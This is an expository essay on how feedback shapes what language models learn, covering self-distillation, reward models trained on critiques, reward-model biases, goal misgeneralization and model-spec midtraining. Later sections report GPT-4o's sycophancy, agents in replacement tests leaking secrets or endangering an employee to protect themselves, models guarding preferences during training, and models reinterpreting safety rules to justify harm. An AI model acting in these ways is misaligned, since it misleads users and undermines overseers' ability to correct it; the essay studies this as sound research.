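SDPO differs from GRPO both in the information it uses and in how it distributes credit. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the extra information and the finer credit helped.

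The SDPO experiments also compared different kinds of feedback. The model reached 39.9% with only error messages and failed tests, 42.6% with only a successful answer, and 48.3% with both. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size and was very small for the smallest Qwen3 model. A model can teach itself little from an error message it can't interpret, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

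Part of SDPO's benefit does not depend on explanations. In a second set of experiments, on science questions and software tool use, the only feedback was a successful answer by the same model. SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

### Do the gains extend to new problems?

A serious weakness of the LiveCodeBench result is that it doesn't show whether the model can solve problems it has never seen. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on all 131 problems with half of each problem's tests hidden, then evaluated it on the same problems with all the tests. The result therefore shows only whether programs that pass the visible tests also pass the hidden ones.

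In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. They trained three models for 200 steps, with four runs for each method. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
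| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO was again ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, the point at which Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods. But GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen3 models, and SDPO did not improve any of the three models on new problems. The models trained with SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem, which suggests that they had partly memorized solutions.

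Models trained with SDPO learned faster, but they learned how to solve particular problems, while models trained on bare verdicts learned something that carried over to other problems. Similarly, in an experiment that Shute reports, students who were given the correct answer remembered more but did no better on new tasks. SDPO probably has this effect because its teacher often sees a successful answer, and a student that imitates the teacher can learn the answer without learning how to find it.

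Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO and GRPO scored nearly the same on new science questions from the fields used in training (averages of 66.1% and 67.0%, including tool use). But when they trained Qwen3-8B on one science, SDPO lowered its average on the other sciences and tool use by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. Hübotter and colleagues had found no such large drop after training on code. Their SDPO model averaged 42.4% on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following, compared with 41.8% for GRPO and 43.5% before training. Forgetting may depend on what the training covers and which other abilities researchers test.

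*I-SDPO* (2026) reports a better result for SDPO, which scored about 9 points higher than GRPO on four fields of science with the same Qwen3-8B model. Limiting self-distillation to the phase when it works better than the rewards added another 4.6 points. The paper's rationale is that feedback gives the model a direction even when all its attempts fail and rewards are uninformative, but the teacher's biases can interfere with learning once some attempts succeed. Adhinarta and colleagues' measurements fit this account. SDPO's updates were much more consistent from run to run than GRPO's, but for Qwen3-8B on programming problems, they pointed somewhat away from the direction that would have improved performance on new problems.

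Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether models use the content of the information, using a related method in which the teacher sees a written solution to a mathematics problem and reasons at length, while the student answers without such reasoning. After training, Qwen3-8B scored about the same whether the teacher had seen the right solution (33.1%) or the solution to a different problem (33.2%), and it scored higher when the teacher had seen no solution (44.6%). The student had learned to reason at length like its teacher, and the solutions contributed nothing. A gain from adding feedback is therefore not enough to show that the model learned from the feedback's content. Experiments on critiques would be more convincing if they included a similar control, with critiques of a different answer.

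These findings don't refute Song and colleagues' results. Their method weights revisions by the reward they earn, so the model is trained less strongly to imitate revisions that fail. Their gains on MATH500 also came after training on a different collection of problems, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain them. But those gains were small, and the large ones came on puzzles much like the training puzzles.

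### Judging steps or final answers

Before researchers trained models on critiques, they debated whether overseers should judge each step of a solution or only the final answer. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on grade-school math problems. Both methods led to about the same share of correct final answers, but models given feedback only on final answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. Judging the steps therefore changed what the models learned in a way that final-answer accuracy didn't show.

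A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage on harder problems. They trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions. The reward model trained on people's judgments of individual steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

Despite this result, verdicts on final answers have become the standard for training on math and code. A program can check an answer with little computation, while judging steps usually requires training another model. In figures that Zhang and colleagues collected for one 7-billion-parameter model, neither approach was consistently better. A method with rewards for intermediate steps scored higher on MATH500 (81.4% versus 78.0%), but one that used only final answers scored higher on AIME 2024 (33.4% versus 17.0%). The two methods also differ in other ways, so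 this is weak evidence about the value of judging steps. Self-distillation and critiques are newer ways to get similar information about where a mistake is, without labels for every step.

### Reward models trained on scores or on written judgments

An overseer can also give natural-language feedback to the reward model, which then gives the main model an ordinary score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on tasks without checkable answers. Their experiment is the closest test so far of whether explanations change what a model learns as well as how fast it learns.

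In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert. For each story it judged, it wrote a detailed critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. A reward model, also built from Qwen3-8B, learned from these judgments and then scored the writer's stories during reinforcement learning. At regular intervals during training, Claude judged a new batch of stories and the researchers updated the reward model.

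Training directly on the expert's scores for every story raised the writer's average score by 39 points, but doing so requires far more judgments than a human expert could supply. Ye and Benton therefore measured what share of that improvement each reward model achieved.

| What the reward model learned from | Expert judgments, at the start and per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 20,000 and 10,000 | Over-optimization within 200 steps in every round |
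| Critiques and scores | 20,000 and 10,000 | The full improvement |
| Critiques and scores | 3,000 and 1,500 | About 80% of the improvement |
| Critiques only | 3,000 and 1,500 | About 80% of the improvement |

Ye and Benton trained the reward model in the last row without the expert's scores. They gave it a story and the expert's critique and had it write its own evaluation and score. They discarded evaluations that mentioned the critique, then trained the reward model to produce the remaining ones from the story alone. It did as well as a reward model that also received the scores, so the scores seem to have added little once the critiques were available.

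The experiment in the first row shows that the type of feedback can affect what a reward model learns, not just how fast it learns. Each update made the score-trained reward model agree much more closely with the expert about the current stories. But as the writer's stories changed, this agreement collapsed and the expert gave the stories lower scores. The reward model had learned a rule that matched the expert's judgment on familiar stories but not on new ones. With the same number of judgments, the reward model that also learned from critiques stayed in much closer agreement with the expert as the stories changed.

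However, the reward models also differed in form, because the one trained on scores produced a number directly while the others wrote an evaluation first. Writing an evaluation might help a reward model judge unfamiliar stories even if it had never seen an expert's critique. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B wrote evaluations before any training and achieved only 8% of the improvement as a reward model. Still, a fair comparison would need a reward model that writes evaluations but learns only from the expert's scores, and Ye and Benton did not train one.

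The results also call for caution because a language model's critiques may be easier for another language model to learn from than a person's. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and compared scores with critiques only on stories. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. Reward models trained on the full judgments again produced the full improvement, using about a tenth as many expert judgments as direct training.

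Even with critiques, the reward models needed feedback on new kinds of stories. When Ye and Benton retrained the writer from scratch, it reached the full improvement with reward models from the second and third rounds, but not with the one from the first. The first-round model had been trained only on critiques of the untrained writer's stories, so it had learned nothing about the faults that appear later in training.

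### Rubrics and detailed ratings

Critiquing thousands of stories takes a lot of work. An overseer could instead write a single rubric that lists the criteria for a good story and how much each one counts. Ye and Benton had the expert model write such rubrics, each based on about ten evaluated stories, and put them into the reward model's instructions. This achieved up to 35% of the improvement with roughly 3,000 expert judgments, about a fiftieth as many as direct training used.

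Nearly all of that gain came in the first round. In later rounds, the writer soon earned almost the highest possible score under the rubric, while the expert's opinion of its stories got worse. Writing new rubrics after the expert had seen the latest stories did not fix this. Replacing the rubric in the instructions with complete examples of the expert's grading usually led to over-optimization even sooner. For the experiment plans, a rubric was no better than ordinary grading instructions, which achieved 39% of the improvement.

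Feedback in words can therefore fail in the same way as scores. The writer may learn to produce stories that meet every criterion in the reward model's rubric but still read badly. Ye and Benton suggest that after a writer has trained against a reward model, changing the reward model's instructions is no longer enough to correct its judgment. Changing its weights worked much better.

Numerical ratings can also be more specific without being more useful. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated by how satisfied they were with each one. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or funny and whether it showed the requested objects, then combined these into an overall rating. The simpler model predicted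 people's ratings of new images better.

This result may reflect the particular ratings used more than the effect of detail in general. An AI model rated the separate qualities, and people might have rated them differently. When Collins and colleagues had people compare images favored by the two kinds of reward model, they preferred each kind's images about a quarter of the time and were unsure in the other half of cases.

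To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers replaced people's opinions with an artificial rule that depended only on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a reward model that learned these three qualities did better than one that learned only the overall verdict. Adding other qualities helped little, and a reward model that learned only qualities the rule ignored did far worse.

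The extra ratings also take time. People took 53 seconds on average to say which of two images was better overall, and a total of 186 seconds to compare them on eight separate qualities. An overseer who doesn't know which qualities matter could spend more than three times as long on each pair and end up with a worse reward model.

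## What a model learns where the feedback is silent

Even an overseer who rates a dozen qualities leaves others unrated, and a trained model must still act in cases that no feedback covered. For one common kind of training, a short derivation shows what the model will do in those cases if training works perfectly.

### Equal rewards keep the old odds

Let base(y) be the probability that the starting model, or base model, gives answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. With the usual penalty for drifting away from the base model, training tries to maximize

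(average reward under π) − (1/β) × KL(π, base)

where KL(π, base) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / base(y)]. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. A large β means a weak penalty. Some papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so their formulas contain r/β instead of β × r.

Multiplying the objective by β and collecting terms gives

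Σ π(y) × [β·r(y) + log base(y) − log π(y)] = log Z − KL(π, π\*)

with

π\*(y) = base(y) × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it doesn't depend on π. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π, π\*) is zero, which happens only when the trained model equals π\*. For any two answers A and B, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = base(A) / base(B) × e^(β·(r(A) − r(B)))

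If A and B earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, and the trained model keeps the odds that the base model gave them. Weakening the penalty does not change this, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

Suppose that when the base model is asked for a program that finds the largest number in a list, 10% of its programs are correct, 30% are the faulty version that starts the search at 0, and 60% fail the tests. The first two kinds both pass, because every list in the tests contains a positive number.

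| Program | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 5 | Penalty close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 10% | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong on negative numbers | 1 | 30% | 48% | 74% | 75% |
| Fails the tests | 0 | 60% | 36% | 1% | 0% |

Training raises the pass rate from 40% to almost 100%, but it also raises the share of programs that fail on negative numbers from 30% to 75%, even though the overseer never scored those programs above correct ones. If the overseer adds a test with only negative numbers, the faulty version earns 0, and at β = 5 the model writes a correct program about 94% of the time.

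In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain the formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, e^(β·r) acts as the likelihood, and the trained model is the posterior. Equal rewards therefore give equal likelihoods, which leave the prior odds unchanged, just as the daytime verdicts did not settle whether switch 10 should be on.

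GX-Chen and colleagues note that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, so even a slight difference in reward can have a large effect. With a penalty weight of 0.001 (β = 1,000), a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The base model's habits therefore determine the outcome only among answers with tied rewards. Pass-or-fail tests produce many exact ties, but a reward model gives nearly every answer a slightly different score, so even a small bias in those scores can outweigh the base model's habits.

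### How closely real training follows the formula

Some developers leave out the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that every mixture of passing answers then earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't favor one over another.

Training can also fail to reach π\* with the penalty in place, because a real network may not be able to represent it exactly. Dymetman gives a toy example with three passing answers, which should end up with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Under a weak penalty, a model that nearly keeps these proportions but passes only 93% of the time scores lower on the training objective than one that passes 98% of the time and gives the third answer 88% of its probability. Training for the last few points of accuracy can therefore concentrate the model's probability on a few answers, which may not be the ones it originally preferred.

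Limited sampling more reliably pushes a model toward what it already tended to do. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that correct answers the base model already favored are more likely to be reinforced, and gain more when they are. Training can't reward a program the model never wrote, and in the example above, a group of five attempts contains at least one program of the faulty kind 83% of the time, but a fully correct one only 41% of the time.

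Both papers on lost variety propose remedies. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the base model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally likely. This helps when the goal is variety, but it would not fix the faulty program, because both passing versions would still count as good and the model would write each about half the time.

Experiments partly support the view that training filters what the base model already does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Training raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by about 4.8 points with 4 to 16 attempts, but with 64 attempts the base model solved more problems. On a set this small, 4.8 points is only one or two problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026)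 found that reinforcement learning added little to the same base model's accuracy once its answers began with a suitable cue. The training had changed the models' probabilities most in those opening tokens.

However, rewards can evidently teach a model to do things its base model hardly ever did. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a different objective solved three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither its base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved. The base model assigned very low probabilities to the 15 successful solutions. The derivation applies to choices among answers that receive the same reward.

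### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may already have biases before it is trained to imitate an overseer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested for such biases in ten leading reward models with public weights, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. They gave each model 54 versions of two questions, which asked for the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever in one word, and compared how the models ranked words from a psychological dictionary. Some of the words concern agency, or the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and others concern communion, or relationships with other people (love, family, friendship).

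On the "greatest thing" questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst thing" questions. The differences had effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43. On average, the ten top-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both families favored communion words, but the Llama-based models gave more weight to agency.

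These ten models came from several developers who used different data, so comparing them can't show by itself that the base models caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the base models' word probabilities. They found the same split in Gemma and Llama before any reward training, even in the versions that had only been through pretraining.

They also trained new reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, using the same settings and preference data for both. Runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. In a run on about 77,000, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. Across runs, more data left a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. The choice between two preference datasets made little difference.

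Two other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen leaned toward communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their gap with the others remained after 100,000 comparisons. Another team trained Gemma- and Llama-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the gap between them was also large. But that team's method deliberately preserves part of the original language model, which may also preserve its leanings.

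A likely reason for this persistence is that ordinary preference data contains little information about love and freedom, because people who choose the better of two chatbot replies are mostly judging something else. If so, a few hundred comparisons chosen to address these values might have more effect than another 100,000 general ones, but Christian and colleagues did not test this.

The base model can then influence the finished model in two ways. The penalty preserves the base model's odds among tied answers, and the reward model breaks ties in a direction that comes from its own pretraining. If an overseer is indifferent between two answers but the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher, then at β = 10 that difference multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by e^5, or about 148.

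The evidence is limited because one-word answers reveal only a little about a model's values, and the controlled training used only small models. However, Christian and colleagues compared how strongly Gemma and Llama favored "Love" or "Freedom" as the greatest thing, and found the same difference in all 21 pairings of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The difference generally grew with size, so the effect is not obviously confined to small models. The pattern also fits Anthropic's finding that models revert to behavior from pretraining where safety data is sparse.

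### Easy features that go with approval

A reward model can also learn a bias from the feedback, because people's choices do not show their reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026) note in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the model may therefore learn to favor longer or more polite answers instead of better ones.

Length is the standard example. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so "prefer detail" and "prefer length" agree on most of the data. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) treat formatting and flattering agreement as features of the same kind in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. Their correction trains the reward model so that its internal activity contains as little information as possible about a chosen feature, such as which of two answers is longer. This amounts to more specific feedback, since the developer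 specifies what should not count, but it works only for features the developer has thought of.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how much features such as harmlessness and eloquence affected a small reward model's scores. They compared the model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had published to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. Before training, being harmless lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points, other things being equal; afterward, it raised the score by 2.09 points. The comparisons thus taught much of what they were intended to teach. The model still rewarded eloquence, but the bonus fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

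In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the answer that people rejected. In 8%, it was right before training and wrong afterward. Incorrect labels probably explain some of these errors. Where the reward model stayed wrong, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time when judging the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

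In the best-known case of a model learning to please, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

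OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and said that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users' feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

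When an answer both helps a user and makes them feel good, a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two they liked. An optional comment box would not necessarily have solved the problem, because a user who enjoys being agreed with might write that the answer was insightful. In some cases the ratings were probably unambiguous, since users may have preferred the flattering answer to an honest one. The feedback then expressed a real preference, but one that OpenAI did not want to train on. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

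OpenAI's tests had the same gap as its training signal. The standard evaluations looked good, but no evaluation that could affect a release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if the trial measured the same kind of approval as the training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

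The episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data.

### A coin at the end of the level

Simple video games allow a cleaner test, because researchers can set the reward exactly and then move objects in the game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a game called CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

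In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what the reward was for. In an ordinary failure, the agent would fall into a pit or stand still. The reward for getting the coin was correct throughout, but going right always led to the coin in training, so the reward never distinguished between the two goals.

Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was in a new place. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie along the way. The paper considers it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, in which case it had learned nothing about coins.

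Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute is simpler or brings more frequent rewards. Which substitute an agent will learn is hard to predict. One of their agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so color had mattered more than shape.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent went for coins anywhere. Once the two rules led to different actions in some levels, the reward was enough without any explanation from the overseer. In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent trained to find cheese near one corner kept relying on the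 location unless the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training.

### Does a model acquire aims of its own?

Researchers disagree about whether the CoinRun agent is a small version of a more worrying problem, in which a model acquires aims of its own. An aim here is an outcome that a model steers toward across many situations, including unfamiliar ones, and it is the model's own if no instruction or feedback asked for it. Some expect sufficiently capable models to acquire such aims and keep them. Others think inherited habits and shortcuts explain what researchers have seen so far.

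The case for aims is that a model can't complete long and varied projects with memorized responses, so training on such projects favors systems that pursue outcomes flexibly. But a system rewarded for an outcome may learn to pursue something that usually accompanies it instead. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. People kept these aims after inventing contraception, and they understand that evolution did not select for them. A capable model might similarly understand what its overseer wants without sharing that aim.

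Experiments with simple agents show that coherent preferences can arise over choices the reward never covered. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and color in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second object. They tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and gave each object a single score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. The agents' choices were thus mostly consistent, even though training had never offered a choice between rewarded objects.

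The agent's preferences also lasted. It was still drawn to a shape or color from the first object after the second stage of training, even if the second object did not have that feature. When both objects shared a feature, the agent's existing preference for it grew and made it harder to learn to value the second object's new feature.

By this argument, persistence could become deliberate in a more capable system. A model that pursues an aim and understands its training has a reason to behave as the overseer wishes, because otherwise training may replace the aim. It also has reasons to avoid being shut down and to gain influence, since both help with almost any aim. Researchers have reported that some language models act to protect their existing preferences during training. If this becomes common, good behavior under observation will be weaker evidence of what a model would do unobserved.

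The case for habits and shortcuts is that they explain the same results with fewer assumptions. The equal-reward formula uses only the base model's probabilities to predict what fills a gap in the feedback. The difference between Gemma and Llama was visible before anyone trained the reward models, so we don't need to assume that training gave the reward models a new aim. It is also unclear whether the CoinRun agent has a single goal, because Langosco and colleagues found that the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts rewards had learned different substitutes for the coin.

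Brown and Young's results also fit this view quite well. Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences from a few numbers for each pipeline that rise or fall with what earns reward, much as in theories of how animals learn associations. The predictions held up for kinds of training that they had not used to fit the method. Shape usually mattered more than color, which agrees with earlier findings about this type of neural network. Preferences that follow so closely from training history and network design are hardly the agent's own in any deep sense, although they may still cause problems.

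Language models give another reason to be cautious about attributing aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always fetched it and succeeded, but useless goal-like objects also influenced its behavior. The paper conjectures that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent was trained where keys were scarce and rewarded only for opening chests, and it later gathered far more keys than it needed. An observer could describe both agents as wanting keys, but the first probably got the tendency from text and the second from its rewards.

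The two accounts predict different things, at least in their pure forms.

| Situation | If the model has aims of its own | If habits and shortcuts fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual route to an outcome is blocked | It finds a new route to the same outcome | It gets stuck or follows another familiar cue |
| Different base models receive the same feedback | Capable models increasingly share behavior that protects their aims, whatever those are | Models differ in ways that their base models already showed |
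| The overseer adds more varied cases | Behavior may improve only where the model expects to be observed | Behavior improves in unobserved cases too |
| Models become more capable | They guard their aims more often and more skillfully | Guarding depends mainly on prompts and training text that suggest it |

Christian and colleagues' results support the right-hand column in the second row, and the CoinRun results support it in the third. But both come from systems with little or no ability to reason about their own training. People who expect aims mostly make that prediction about systems that can do this, so the results are weak evidence against it. Guarding is better evidence for aims, but it isn't decisive, because pretraining text contains many stories about machines that resist being changed, and a model could reproduce that pattern from habit.

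For the gaps that researchers have traced in detail, habits and shortcuts are currently a better explanation than aims. The distinction between habits and aims may become less sharp as models improve, because a habit that survives retraining, applies in new situations and draws on all of a model's abilities would be as hard to correct as an aim.

In either case, overseers can begin by giving feedback on examples where the intended rule and its likely substitutes disagree. If habits fill the gaps, testing the base model can show where to look, as the word probabilities of Gemma and Llama did. If a model has aims that it protects, a good result on the added examples is less reassuring, because the model would have a reason to produce it whether or not it had learned the intended rule.

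## Giving the model the reasons behind the judgments

Adding examples that separate the intended rule from its substitutes helps only with substitutes the overseer has thought of. An overseer can also tell the model why some answers are better than others, and hope that the reason covers cases nobody listed. Developers have already written down many of these reasons in model specs, also called constitutions, which describe how they want their models to behave and often why. In 2026, several research groups tested whether training on such explanations changes what a model learns from examples.

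### Written principles before 2026

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises answers according to a list of written principles, then learns to produce the revised versions. A model also compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace human judgments in reinforcement learning. Although the principles guide the judge, the model in training still learns from revised answers and rewards that don't include the reasons behind them.

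Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that large models could learn broadly harmless behavior from a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", instead of a long list of principles. But detailed principles gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

Precise principles also help judges agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) points out that judges may disagree about a vague rule, such as being good and respectful, but should give similar verdicts on a precise one. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) note in *From Constitutions to Control* that even detailed instructions leave a lot of latitude in how to reward particular behaviors and balance competing goals. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria so that developers could see and adjust those choices.

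OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches the model the principles more directly. Developers put their rules in a model's prompt, and the model reasons about them in writing as it answers requests. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the rules without seeing them.

### One set of examples, two values

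Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from the problem that demonstrations of good behavior fit many different rules. Their method teaches the model about the spec before it sees the demonstrations:

1. The developer writes a spec that covers both the behavior and the reasons for it.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents about the spec, such as internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.
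3. The developer trains a pretrained model to predict these documents, just as it learned to predict other text in pretraining. This stage is called midtraining because it normally comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec asks.

At each of these steps, the model learns by imitating documents or demonstrations. It gets no feedback on its own behavior, but the training still tests what happens when a learner gets reasons along with examples of right answers.

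In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used conversations in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, or American things, or might just like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

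The two models learned different values. The model with the affordability spec preferred more accessible items in art, transportation and fashion, while the one with the pro-America spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These values were less clear in models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations, so the conversations contributed too.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* also reports that the documents had to present the cheese preferences as a consequence of the value. Including both in the same documents was not enough. This makes it less likely that the model simply picked up a general pro-American tone.

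The cheese conversations are a tie in the sense of the equal-reward derivation, and the documents change the odds the model starts with. The explanation therefore changed what the models learned, not only how fast they learned it.

### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does harm to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model manages a company's email and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It then has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking company secrets or endangering an employee.

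The fine-tuning conversations were much simpler, each consisting of one request and one answer, with no email or tools. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence.

| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
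|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row copies only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, so it does not show how well OpenAI's full method would do. The spec also dealt directly with self-preservation, the temptation in the test. The result shows that the explanation carried over from conversations to agents, but a general-purpose constitution might not have had the same effect.

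The order of training may also matter. In the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, an author said the team midtrained finished chat models for these tests to find out whether the method could help models already in use. A commenter argued that a model should be trained on the documents before it has any concept of itself. A model that already knows it is an AI in training might treat the spec as a role it had better play for now, which would be a problem if models acquire aims they protect.

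Midtraining on 41 million tokens of documents also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed for the same performance by a factor of 10 to 60. But when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to as many as 80,000 examples, training Qwen3-32B on demonstrations with written reasoning worked as well without midtraining. Misalignment was then close to zero with either method, so the test could no longer distinguish them. The documents may mainly have made learning faster on this test. The cheese experiment is stronger evidence that they change what a model learns.

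### More rules or more reasons

A developer can make a spec more specific by adding rules for more cases or by explaining the rules it already has. For the program that finds the largest number in a list, an extra rule might be "If every number is negative, return the one closest to zero." A reason might be "Another program will look up your answer in the list, so it has to be there." The reason settles the all-negative case too, and it also shows that 0 is the wrong answer for an empty list, which the extra rule doesn't cover.

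Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules, training one model for each. One spec had only the rules, one added many subrules, and one explained the values behind the rules. The two longer specs were the same length, and all three models trained on the same amount of text. Adding subrules and explaining the values both reduced misaligned behavior.

Giving reasons helped especially to prevent what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. In one case The Decoder describes, models facing deletion argued that deletion was the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent.

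| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

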